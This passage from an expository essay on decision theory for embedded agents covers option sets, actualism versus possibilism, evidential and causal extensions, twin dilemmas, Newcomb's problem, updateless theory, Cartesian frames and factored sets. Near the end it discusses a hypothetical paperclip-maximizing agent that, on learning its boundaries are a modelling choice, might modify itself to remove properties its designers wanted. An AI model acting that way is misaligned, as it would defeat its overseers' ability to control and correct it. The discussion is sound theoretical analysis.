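Some later work on how agents discover options also starts from a given list. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), an agent begins with an act and its negation, then divides the act into more specific versions. Hyperion might divide fighting into fighting at dawn and fighting at night. The agent can find new acts by dividing a catch-all option such as "do something else" in the same way. According to the paper, an agent that can imagine ever finer distinctions may still have a finite list of acts, because its control has limited precision. Desirability tracking could help locate that limit. If Hyperion learned that a night attack was best but his credence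 in attacking at night didn't rise, the finer division would go beyond what he controls.

The online essay *coherent care* cites Herrmann's proposal as a way to determine an agent's available actions from its beliefs and values. The essay also argues that a decision problem is a fair test of an agent only if the agent's beliefs match what happens when it faces the problem. On one version of this requirement, the agent must assign credence 0 to every act it won't choose. Applying Herrmann's test to its credences at the moment of choice would then reveal at most one option. Finding the rest would require applying the test to an earlier state, in which the agent still had something to learn.

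## How much one choice covers: moments, plans, policies and copies

An agent that knows what it controls may still be unsure how much a single choice settles. If Hyperion decides to fight, he has to gather his army, march out and attack, and he could turn back at each stage. "Hyperion fights" might be one option or a long series of them. Similarly, if another machine elsewhere runs the agent's program, a single choice might settle what both of them do.

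### Whether later acts belong to a present option

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave this problem its best-known example in 1986. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. These numbers fit the story:

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| He accepts and writes the review | 100 |
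| He declines, and the journal asks the next-best reviewer | 75 |
| He accepts and never writes the review | −100 |

If he can choose accepting and writing as a single option, that is his best option, and he should start by accepting. If he can only choose today between accepting and declining, he should decline, because accepting would lead to an outcome worth −100.

Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge an act by what would actually follow it, including the agent's own later failings, so they say the professor should decline. Possibilists find the best complete course of action open to the agent and require every act in it, so they traditionally say he should accept. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore defends a form of possibilism with a narrower view of what is open to an agent.

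Actualism has trouble with acts that contain other acts. If accepting and writing is one of the professor's options, it is better than every alternative, so he ought to do it. Yet actualists also hold that he ought not to accept, and he can't accept and write without accepting. Normally, if someone ought to write a check and mail it, we conclude that they ought to write it. A cruder form of actualism compares each act only with not doing it. Portmore adapts a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross in which Alice is about to hand a rival a fatal glass of arsenic. Drain cleaner would injure the rival without killing her, so on this view Alice ought to hand her drain cleaner. The same reasoning implies that she ought to hand her bleach and that she ought to hand her ammonia, although she has only one glass.

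Possibilism avoids these results but needs a limit on which courses of action are open. Traditional possibilists count something as an option if the agent would do it given the right intentions at the right times. Portmore tests this on Safar, who would save a thousand lives by opening a safe with a seven-digit combination. He would enter each correct digit if he intended to at that moment. But he can hold only one digit in mind at a time and nobody will prompt him, so he would fail even if someone told him the combination. Portmore finds it absurd to say that Safar now has the option to open the safe.

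Portmore himself proposes that something is an option for an agent now only if it depends on how the agent responds to its reasons now. In another paper, *What Are Our Options?*, he describes options as the acts that are "scrupulously securable" by the agent at the time. Nothing that Professor Procrastinate could do, think or intend today would get the review written, so writing it isn't one of his present options, and he should decline. Portmore contrasts him with Professor Malice, who always does what he intends but hates the book's author. If Malice accepted, he would write an unfair review. But he could form the intention today to write a fair one, and he would then carry it out. Portmore concludes that Malice ought to accept.

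The question of what to hold fixed also arises for acts done at the same time. In Portmore's Two Drugs case, Dr. Singh can inject a patient with drug A using her right hand and with drug B using her left.

| | She gives A | She doesn't give A |
|---|---|---|
| She gives B | Patient recovers | Patient dies |
| She doesn't give B | Patient dies | Patient lives with an incurable, painful illness |

Dr. Singh is the patient's jilted lover, and she is going to kill him by giving him A alone. An actualist takes it as given that she won't give B and concludes that she shouldn't give A. Portmore objects that she has as much control over her left hand as over her right, so she shouldn't treat either as part of her circumstances. He reports that Jackson has since changed his mind and now thinks she ought to give A. Similarly, if a robot needs both arms to lift a wide crate, and each arm's program is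 written on the assumption that the other arm will stay still, neither arm will move.

Portmore's view is less convincing as advice to Malice. A friend who knew him well would tell him to decline, because accepting will end badly. Portmore can reply that Malice could give up his spite today, so it is no excuse. That is a good reason to criticise Malice, but the journal's editor, who only wants to predict what he will do, should still ask someone else.

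The expected-utility rule can handle cases where the agent cannot now control a later act. If the professor's credence that he would write the review after accepting is $p$, accepting is worth $100p-100(1-p)=200p-100$, which is more than 75 only when $p$ is above 0.875. This treats his later conduct as a state, like the weather. Portmore accepts this reasoning for someone who will drink too much tonight whatever they intend now, and who should therefore arrange a ride home. But Dr. Singh would be mistaken to merely assign a probability to her left hand's movement, because her present decision settles that movement.

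### One act per moment

Every act changes an embedded agent a little, since the agent is part of what it acts on. The blog post *You Only Get One Shot* therefore suggests thinking of the agent as a series of "actor-moments". Each can act once before it becomes part of the world's history, and its act shapes a future that may or may not contain similar actor-moments. On this view, updating a memory is a special case of modifying oneself, which is a special case of building a successor.

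Before carrying a crate to a distant shelf, the warehouse robot might store the instruction "recharge when the battery falls to 20%". If the robot is a series of actor-moments, its option was only to store the instruction, not to choose the whole plan, because the recharging depends on whether a later actor-moment reads the instruction and obeys it. If the robot's credence that this will happen is 0.9, recharging in time is worth 10, and running flat is worth −40, then the expected value of storing the instruction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5.

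Portmore's version of Professor Procrastinate supports this way of thinking. Before the book arrives, the professor undergoes something like teletransportation, and it is unclear whether he is the person who comes out. On the traditional possibilist account, he has the option of accepting and writing only if he is that person. Whether he should accept would then depend on a puzzle about personal identity, even though people care only about whether his acceptance would lead to a review. The same puzzle could arise each time the robot's designers moved its memory to a new body, but the robot wouldn't need to solve it to predict whether the new body will recharge.

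The post offers the idea as an aid to intuition and grants that treating an agent as persisting through time is usually a good approximation. It leaves open what counts as an act, and suggests only that the length of a moment should depend on the agent's algorithm. But if a moment is a single cycle of the robot's processor, no actor-moment lasts long enough to compare two options, so none can choose, much like Koon's duplicate who dies before she can decide. If a moment lasts a whole deliberation, it contains many physical steps, and something could change the agent at any of them.

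### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

An agent that chooses one act at a time still has to predict its later acts to value the present one. An evidential decision theorist can also treat those later acts as evidence about the world. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) examines this possibility for an agent that is part of its environment and lives for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a percept. A hidden state, such as a fact about the agent's own body, can influence both its percepts and its acts. The agent's model of the world therefore includes probabilities for its own acts, all of which must be above 0.

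Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a sequence of choices. The action-evidential version predicts the next percept $e$ from the history so far, $h$, using $P(e\mid h,a)$, which treats only the next act $a$ as evidence. The policy-evidential version uses $P(e\mid h,\pi)$, which treats the agent's whole policy $\pi$ for the rest of its life as evidence. They describe the contrast as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

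Causal decision theory has only one extension, which uses $P(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$. The "do" means the act is set from outside the model, which cuts the link from the hidden state to the act, so the act is not evidence about that state. Setting the whole policy this way gives the same probability for the next percept, because later acts can't affect an earlier percept and, once the link is cut, aren't evidence about its causes either.

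The two evidential versions can disagree. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being infected. It can see a doctor, which costs 4 and cures any infection, or it can skip the visit, in which case an infection costs 10. An agent that skips the visit may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Out of 1,000 such agents, the numbers would be as follows:

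| | Infected (500) | Healthy (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |
| Meet a kitten and leave it alone | 20 | 400 |

Both kinds of evidential agent would leave a kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news about their health. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this as evidence until it meets one. It reckons with a 0.4 chance of being ill without meeting a kitten, and a 0.6 chance of meeting one. If it then leaves the kitten alone, its chance of infection is 20/420, or 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

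$$0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)\approx-4.3$$

so the agent pays 4 to see the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent treats leaving kittens alone as evidence about whether it is infected from the start. In the formal model, agents that meet no kitten still make a second choice, which has no effect, and half of them make the choice the policy prescribes. The policy "skip the doctor and leave kittens alone" therefore fits 200 + 20 + 400 = 620 of the agents, of whom 220 are infected. Skipping the doctor is worth −10 × 220/620, or about −3.5, and the agent stays at home.

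This result depends on the choice that has no effect. Without it, the policy would fit all 400 infected agents who meet no kitten, since they never get a chance to depart from it. Then 420 of 820 agents would be infected, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor. The formula depends on which histories are consistent with a policy, not on how an agent would have behaved in situations it never reached. If leaving kittens alone were a standing disposition, found in a fifth of infected agents and four fifths of healthy ones whether or not they met a kitten, the policy would be much stronger evidence of being healthy, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. So "the kind of agent I am" can mean at least two things, which lead to different choices.

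A causal agent would pet the kitten, because petting doesn't cause infection. It would also go to the doctor, because it values skipping the visit at −4.4. But its choices depend on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to chance events in the environment without changing the probability of anything observable. This doesn't affect the evidential agents' choices, but it may change the causal agent's. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

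A policy-evidential agent might manipulate its own evidence, for example by adopting a policy of doing something very improbable whenever it rains, in order to make rain less likely. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by requiring the agent to choose only policies it would still want to follow when the time came. Once it was raining, doing something odd would usually not be the best act.

### One robot or two

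The warehouse has a second robot that runs the same program. Suppose each robot's aisle is blocked by a crate that only the other robot can reach. Each robot starts with a value of 1. Moving the other robot's crate lowers a robot's own value by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The robots have identical inputs and can't communicate. This is a twin prisoner's dilemma, where moving the crate is cooperating and leaving it is defecting. The table gives the first robot's value and then the second's.

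| | Second robot cooperates | Second robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First robot defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the first robot's choice covers only its own arm, it should defect, since defecting is better by 1 whatever the second robot does. Causal decision theory and standard game theory both recommend this. Both robots then defect, and each gets 1. If the choice covers both robots, either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives each robot 2 instead of 1. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer may depend on where an agent draws the boundary around "yourself".

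Holding the second robot's act fixed differs from the similar-looking mistake of holding Dr. Singh's left hand fixed. A single intention moves both of her hands, but each robot has its own processor, so a fault that changed the first robot's command wouldn't change the second's. Schwarz's definition of ability also favours the narrow reading, because varying the first robot's beliefs and desires doesn't change the second robot.

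On Herrmann's test for control, whether an agent controls its copy depends partly on what their shared program already does. Both robots might cooperate by default but defect if they learned that the crates were fragile. If they always learn the same things, the partition into "both cooperate" and "both defect" can pass the test, because what the robots do follows what is best for them as a pair. The partition fails for robots that always defect, since nothing they learn leads them both to cooperate.

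Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation even though the first robot chooses only its own movement, because that movement is evidence about what the second robot will do. If the first robot has credence $q$ that the second will do the same as it does, cooperating is worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $q+3(1-q)=3-2q$. Cooperation is better when $q$ is above three quarters, so the two programs don't have to be identical. Demski and Garrabrant mention another idea, that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself and much less over agents that are merely similar, but they leave open how this would work.

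### Newcomb's problem

A copy can matter even if it exists only as part of a prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, the prediction is a copy's choice, and the agent and its copy will choose the same way, as the two robots do.

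Everitt and colleagues calculate that, if the predictor errs 1% of the time, an evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent that thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000. Other credences would change the causal agent's totals, but taking both would still be worth $1,000 more because the contents are already settled. The evidential agent would still take one box with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time.

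Causal agents will pay to settle their later choice in advance. In another variant from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can spend $300,000, before the prediction, on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs because the contract will make taking one box the better choice later, and the predictor will foresee this. The agent ends up with $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it would expect without the contract. An evidential agent doesn't buy the contract because it would take one box anyway.

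Suppose an evidential agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about what is inside, so it takes both boxes. An agent that looks should therefore expect the predictor to have left the box empty, and both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking. The policy "look, and then take one box" is worth $990,000 by the policy-evidential formula, the same as not looking. But the agent can't choose this policy, because it would take both boxes as soon as it saw the money.

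Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, causal decision theory does badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory does badly in the parasite cases, so they accept neither. Defenders of taking both boxes reject the standard, arguing that the predictor rewards a certain kind of agent and that an agent already facing the boxes can't change which kind it was.

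### Choosing the output of a program

In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses the output of the computation it is running, and this choice covers every place where the computation runs. If the robots' program outputs "cooperate", both robots cooperate. If the agent's program outputs "one box", so does the predictor's simulation of it. The agent's choice doesn't cause the prediction, but the two aren't independent.

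In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses among whole policies. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to doing. Such an agent can therefore see the million dollars in Newcomb's opaque box and still leave the other $1,000 behind.

A card game illustrates the theory. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob has an incentive to be honest, and he is good at working out how Alice plays.

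| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only low cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only high cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show no card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so her best policy is to show nothing. But suppose that she has drawn a low card and will play only once. Showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents. She should show it if her options are acts, but hide it if they are policies.

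Demski and Garrabrant note that this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In the usual version of that problem, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Yet when the predictor asks for the money, the coin has already landed tails and paying gains you nothing.

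Someone writing Alice's program before the deal should clearly have it hide every card. It is less clear whether Alice, once she holds a low card, can still choose that policy. She can hide this card, but she can't affect a game in which she drew a high one. A supporter of updateless theory would answer that Bob's ability to predict her connects the two games. If she is disposed to show low cards, she would have lost a dollar with a high card. Both sides agree on the payoffs in the table but disagree about whether a loss in a situation Alice knows she isn't in should count against showing her low card.

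Choosing a policy also requires foresight. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can anticipate every situation, but an agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of new possibilities. Savage dismissed the idea of choosing one policy for a whole life as ridiculous, and an embedded agent doesn't even have the list of such policies at the start.

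Another objection, which also applies to functional theory, is that a fixed program with fixed inputs has only one possible output. If the robots' program gives "defect" on today's inputs, then it can no more give "cooperate" on those inputs than 7 + 5 can equal 13. To compare the two outputs, the agent has to work out what would follow from something logically impossible. According to Demski and Garrabrant, most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle such suppositions. The five-and-ten problem is an example of this reasoning going badly wrong.

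Varying the robots' beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty, because it changes the program's inputs, and the question was what would follow if the program gave a different output on the same inputs. If the first robot supposes that its program gives "cooperate", it also needs a rule for what other robots would do, and it is unclear what that rule should be. A third robot might run a program in another programming language that always happens to give the same answers, and a fourth might run the original program and then do the opposite.

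An agent that hasn't finished its calculation could treat the output as unknown. A person who hasn't worked out the millionth digit of pi can reasonably consider what they would win if it were 7, although that may be mathematically impossible. This lets the robot compare outputs while it is still thinking. But the comparison then depends on its credences about mathematical facts, and the robot needs a reason to connect the other robots' outputs with its own. The reason is obvious for exact copies, but the third and fourth robots would require a further theory. Everitt and colleagues wrote that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless theory or timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional theory.

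### Agents that learn how far their acts extend

Meulemans and colleagues build on the action-evidential theory. Their agent has credences about which "universe" it is in, where a universe gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. By observing both, the agent can learn that another agent tends to act as it does, even if it never sees that agent's program.

Suppose the first of the two robots considers just two universes. In one, the second robot runs the same program, and in the other, it cooperates half the time regardless of what the first robot does. The first robot has credence $w$ in the shared program and considers its own two acts equally likely in each universe. Cooperating is worth $2w+(1-w)=1+w$, and defecting is worth $w+2(1-w)=2-w$, so the robot should cooperate if $w$ is above one half. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent whose initial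 credences favour simple universes will expect some similarity from the start, because a universe takes less information to describe if its agents share code.

To find its best policy, the agent replaces its prediction of its own acts with the policy it is considering and keeps its predictions of what follows each act. These predictions are defined only if the agent gives every act a nonzero probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a "grain of uncertainty", and it holds as long as the agent gives some credence to a universe in which everything happens at random. Because the agent considers each of its acts possible, the calculation involves nothing logically impossible.

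They chose the action-evidential theory partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. They left out functional and policy-evidential theory because they found them hard to formalise for a sequence of choices. The first reason is weak on its own, because treating acts as evidence in this way also makes an agent refuse to pet a kitten for fear that it has a parasite, even though petting the kitten doesn't change whether the agent has it.

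The modeller still supplies the list of actions. Meulemans and colleagues begin with a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts, and every history alternates between the two. The same is true of Self-AIXI, an earlier variant that predicts its own policy separately from its environment. An agent of this kind can learn that the second robot will probably lift when it issues the lift command, but it cannot discover that warming its casing might also belong on the list.

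## Option sets that depend on where the boundary is drawn

An agent can learn a lot about what its commands do and still have only the commands its designers listed. One response is to accept that somebody has to draw a boundary around the agent, and to work out exactly how its options change when the boundary moves. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) does this with a generalised decision table. The options openly come from outside the agent, because the framework's basic assumption is that an agent can freely choose from a given set of acts. Herrmann later proposed deriving control from an agent's own credences.

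### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame $C$ over a set of possible worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that combines one of each into a world:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

If the agent takes option $a$ and the environment is in state $e$, the result is the world $a\cdot e$. A finite frame is therefore a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and a world in each cell. It needs no credences or utilities.

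Within any one frame, the agent is as separate from its environment as a dualistic agent is. But this separation is a feature of that frame's description of the world, and the same set of worlds can have many frames.

An event is a set of worlds, such as all those in which the crate breaks. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, defines what an agent can do about an event $S$:

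$$Ensure(C)=\{S\subseteq W\mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\in S\}$$

$$Prevent(C)=\{S\subseteq W\mid \exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E:\ a\cdot e\notin S\}$$

$$Ctrl(C)=Ensure(C)\cap Prevent(C)$$

The agent can ensure an event if at least one row of the table lies entirely inside it, and can prevent the event if at least one row lies entirely outside it. It controls the event if it can do both.

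### The robot's arm on either side of the boundary

The warehouse robot's problem needs only four worlds. In $m$, a sturdy crate moves. In $b$, the robot lifts a flimsy crate and breaks it. In $s$ and $f$, a sturdy or a flimsy crate stays where it is. If the arm belongs to the agent, the frame is:

| Arm inside the agent | Sturdy crate | Flimsy crate |
|---|---|---|
| Arm lifts | $m$ | $b$ |
| Arm stays still | $s$ | $f$ |

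If the agent is only the computer, the arm belongs to the environment, and whether it works becomes part of the columns:

| Arm outside the agent | Arm works, sturdy crate | Arm works, flimsy crate | Arm stuck, sturdy crate | Arm stuck, flimsy crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send lift command | $m$ | $b$ | $s$ | $f$ |
| Send no command | $s$ | $f$ | $s$ | $f$ |

The worlds are the same in both tables, but the robot can ensure different things:

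| Event | Arm inside | Arm outside |
|---|---|---|
| $\{m,b\}$: the robot lifts the crate | yes | no |
| $\{m,b,s\}$: no flimsy crate stays put | yes | no |
| $\{m,b,f\}$: no sturdy crate stays put | yes | no |
| $\{s,f\}$: the crate stays put | yes | yes |
| $\{m,s,f\}$: nothing breaks | yes | yes |
| $\{b,s,f\}$: no sturdy crate moves | yes | yes |
| $\{m,b,s,f\}$: anything at all | yes | yes |

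If the boundary includes the arm, the robot controls whether the crate is lifted. If the arm is outside the boundary, the robot can prevent lifting by sending no command, but it can't ensure lifting because the arm might be stuck, so it doesn't control whether the crate is lifted.

This standard is strict. One column in which the arm sticks is enough to remove control, even if the arm sticks only once in a million lifts. In Garrabrant's example, an agent can choose whether to carry an umbrella. If the table also has a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every row contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

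Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to frames to future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) takes a step toward this by extending frames to several agents, each with its own events to ensure, prevent and control, and defining a weaker relation called manageability. An agent can manage an event if it can ensure that event on the condition that the other agents behave in a particular way with a stated degree of certainty. If the arm counted as another agent, a robot that was 99% certain the arm would obey could manage the lifting of the crate at that level of certainty.

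### Observing and controlling the same event

In this theory, an agent observes an event if it can make its behaviour depend on whether the event happens. For any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it must also have an option $a$ that gives the same result as $a_0$ where the event happens and the same result as $a_1$ where it doesn't. An event $S$ belongs to $Obs(C)$ if, for every $a_0$ and $a_1$ in $A$, some $a$ in $A$ satisfies

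$$a\cdot e=\begin{cases}a_0\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\in S\\ a_1\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\notin S\end{cases}\qquad\text{for every } e\in E$$

With its arm inside the boundary, the robot doesn't observe whether the crate is sturdy, because no row of its table says "lift if sturdy, otherwise stay still". A sensor would add two rows:

| | Sturdy crate | Flimsy crate |
|---|---|---|
| Arm lifts | $m$ | $b$ |
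| Arm stays still | $s$ | $f$ |
| Arm lifts only if the crate is sturdy | $m$ | $f$ |
| Arm lifts only if the crate is flimsy | $s$ | $b$ |

The robot now observes whether the crate is sturdy. It also gains control over another event, $\{m,f\}$, in which it lifts sturdy crates and leaves flimsy ones alone. A frame thus represents information as a larger set of options, each of which is a policy.

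Garrabrant proves that no event can be both observed and controlled, provided that the environment has at least one possible state. The robot controls whether it lifts the crate. To observe this as well, it would need an option that leaves the crate alone if the robot lifts it, and lifts the crate if the robot leaves it alone. No such option can exist, whether the crate is sturdy or flimsy. The same argument works for any controlled event:

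1. The agent controls $S$, so it has an option $a_1$ whose row lies entirely inside $S$ and an option $a_0$ whose row lies entirely outside $S$.
2. If it also observed $S$, it would have an option $a$ that matches $a_0$ where $S$ happens and $a_1$ where $S$ doesn't happen.
3. Take any column $e$. If $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, it equals $a_0\cdot e$, which isn't in $S$.
4. If $a\cdot e$ isn't in $S$, it equals $a_1\cdot e$, which is in $S$.

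Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $a$ doesn't exist. The environment can't be empty because the proof needs one column. A closely related theorem is that if an agent observes an event and can also ensure it, the event happens in every cell of the table.

Oddly, the definition implies that an agent without choices observes every event. The rock on the warehouse floor has only one option, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ are always the same, and the rock's single row satisfies the condition for every event. "Observing" here means that the agent has every policy that combines its options depending on the event, and the rock has no alternatives to combine.

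### Comparing frames

To compare two frames, Garrabrant and colleagues use a pair of functions called a morphism. For a morphism from $C=(A,E,\cdot)$ to $D=(B,F,\star)$, the function $g$ assigns an option in $B$ to each option in $A$, while $h$ runs the other way and assigns a state in $E$ to each state in $F$. The two must fit together:

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f\qquad\text{for every } a\in A,\ f\in F$$

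Garrabrant interprets a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of $C$ deal with the environment of $D$. If such a morphism exists, the agent of $D$ is at least as strong as the agent of $C$.

A morphism runs from the frame with the arm outside to the frame with the arm inside. It pairs "send lift command" with "arm lifts", "send no command" with "arm stays still", and each kind of crate with the column where the arm works. No morphism runs in the other direction, because "arm lifts" would have to be paired with a command that moved the crate even when the arm was stuck, and no command does. The robot is therefore strictly stronger with its arm inside the boundary.

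One agent can also be part of another. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway discovers a third road through the countryside. The driver before the discovery is an additive subagent of the driver after it. She could become that subagent again by committing not to use the new road.

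A multiplicative subagent is more like one player on a team. The team's action combines what all the players do, and each player's teammates are part of that player's environment. The robot's computer is a multiplicative subagent of the whole robot. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving the arm out of the agent externalising, and moving part of the environment into the agent internalising. They prove that first removing options from an agent and then externalising part of what remains can produce any of its subagents.

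The two robots that run the same program have four options as a team, one for each combination of cooperating and defecting. The first robot alone is a multiplicative subagent of this team and has two options. If the team commits to matching acts, the result is an additive subagent, also with two options, "both cooperate" and "both defect". The theory describes how each of these agents relates to the team, but not which one is choosing.

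The number of options also depends on how finely the modeller describes the worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows as one act if they have the same world in every column, and they count two frames as equivalent if the frames match after all duplicate rows and columns are merged. With the arm inside, the agent strictly has four options, since each command can go with a working or a stuck arm. Three of the four leave the crate in place, so they merge into "arm stays still".

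A finer set of worlds would also record whether the computer had sent the lift command. The robot would then have three options, because sending the command to a stuck arm would differ from sending no command. Oddly, with the arm inside the boundary, one of these options is to have a stuck arm, because everything inside the boundary counts as part of the agent's choice, including its faults.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that moving between coarse and fine descriptions will help with Savage's problem of small worlds, in which the best act in a simplified decision problem might not be the best in a more detailed one. A function from detailed worlds to simpler ones converts any frame over the detailed worlds into a frame over the simpler ones, but it doesn't determine how much detail a particular decision needs.

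### Options as the parts of a partition

Finite factored sets offer a second way to model options, one that doesn't start by dividing the world into agent and environment. Garrabrant describes them in *Finite Factored Sets* as part of work towards a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimising. The model starts with a finite set $\Omega$ of possible situations. A factorisation of $\Omega$ is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that for any choice of one part from each factor, exactly one situation lies in all the chosen parts.

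The robot's situations have three factors: whether the computer sends the lift command, whether the arm works, and whether the crate is sturdy. Each factor has two parts, so there are eight situations. An agent is a partition of these situations, and its parts are its options. Dividing the situations by command gives an agent with two options, and dividing them by command and arm together gives an agent with four. A single factored set therefore contains both ways of drawing the robot's boundary. A set with exactly two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without a label marking which factor is the agent.

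The history of a partition is the smallest collection of factors that determines which part a situation belongs to. Whether the crate moves depends on the command and the arm, so its history contains those two factors. Two partitions are orthogonal, written $\perp$, if their histories share no factors. One partition comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. For example, the command comes before the crate's movement.

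These ideas lead to another definition of observing. Let $A$ be the agent, and let $W$ be a partition that records everything the agent cares about. The agent observes the event $S$ if

$$A\perp\{S,\ \Omega\setminus S\}$$

$$A\perp W\mid\Omega\setminus S$$

Under the first condition, the agent's choice makes no difference to whether $S$ happens. Under the second, if $S$ doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. An agent that meets both conditions can safely act as though $S$ will happen.

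By this definition, a robot that chooses only the command and cares only about the crate observes that its arm works, even without a sensor on the arm. Its command doesn't affect whether the arm is stuck, and if the arm is stuck, the crate stays put whatever the command. This no longer holds if sending current to a stuck arm can start a fire, because the robot's choice then matters when the arm is stuck, so it can't just assume that the arm works. The robot also doesn't observe that the crate is sturdy, because lifting a flimsy crate would break it.

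The first condition fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees the million dollars before choosing. The predictor filled the box because of what the agent would do, so the choice affects whether the box is full. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice doesn't affect how the coin lands, but the second condition fails because the agent's willingness to pay after tails would have determined whether it received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. An agent that sees the money or the coin hasn't "observed" it in this sense, and can't safely ignore the alternative.

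This agrees with updateless decision theory, but the agreement depends on how the modeller chooses the factors. A modeller could give the prediction its own factor, independent of the agent's policy. The part of the policy that applies to a full box would then satisfy both conditions. Deciding whether the agent's policy and the predictor's copy of it are one factor or two is the same problem as deciding how far the agent's choice extends.

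Factored sets also help explain why some partitions make poor option sets. "The crate moves" and "the crate stays put" form a partition, but supposing that the crate stays put leaves open whether the robot sent no command or the arm was stuck. This ambiguity is harmless if only the crate's position matters. But if a stuck arm can catch fire, the supposition doesn't determine whether there is a fire. Dividing the situations by command avoids this ambiguity because the command is a single factor.

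### An interface inside a larger world

A modeller can also keep a fixed interface but put it inside a model of a much larger world. The online essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does this with four sets: the possible states of the environment, the observations, the agent's internal states and its actions. Three functions give the probability of each observation in a given environment state, each internal state after an observation, and each next environment state after an action.

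*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a hypothetical paperclip-maximizing machine that can act only through a computer. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and its observations are the images that a 1080-by-1920-pixel monitor can show. But the states of its environment are all the ways the universe could be, and it ranks them by how many paperclips they contain. It can therefore evaluate a keystroke by its effect on a distant factory.

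With a model of this kind, the warehouse robot could represent its own casing and power switch. The heat from its planning is harder to include, because the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the robot's action. The modeller could add "keep planning" to the list of actions, or include the robot's computer in the environment. The second option would put the computer in the model twice, once as a physical object and once as the agent's internal states.

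The essay acknowledges that "Cartesian boundaries are part of the map, not the territory", and that nobody knows exactly what an agent would do when it discovered this. The agent might change its idea of what counts as an action. For instance, it might start to count becoming a different kind of agent as an action, and then modify itself in a way that removes properties its designers wanted. The essay argues that the discovery probably wouldn't destroy the agent's abilities, since people kept acting after they learned they were made of atoms. That comparison supports the claim about abilities, but it offers little reassurance about which new actions the agent would consider.

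### A circuit that worked as a radio

Physical systems can interact with their surroundings in ways their designers never listed. Bird and Layzell (2002) give an example in *The evolved radio and its implications*. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors, on a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

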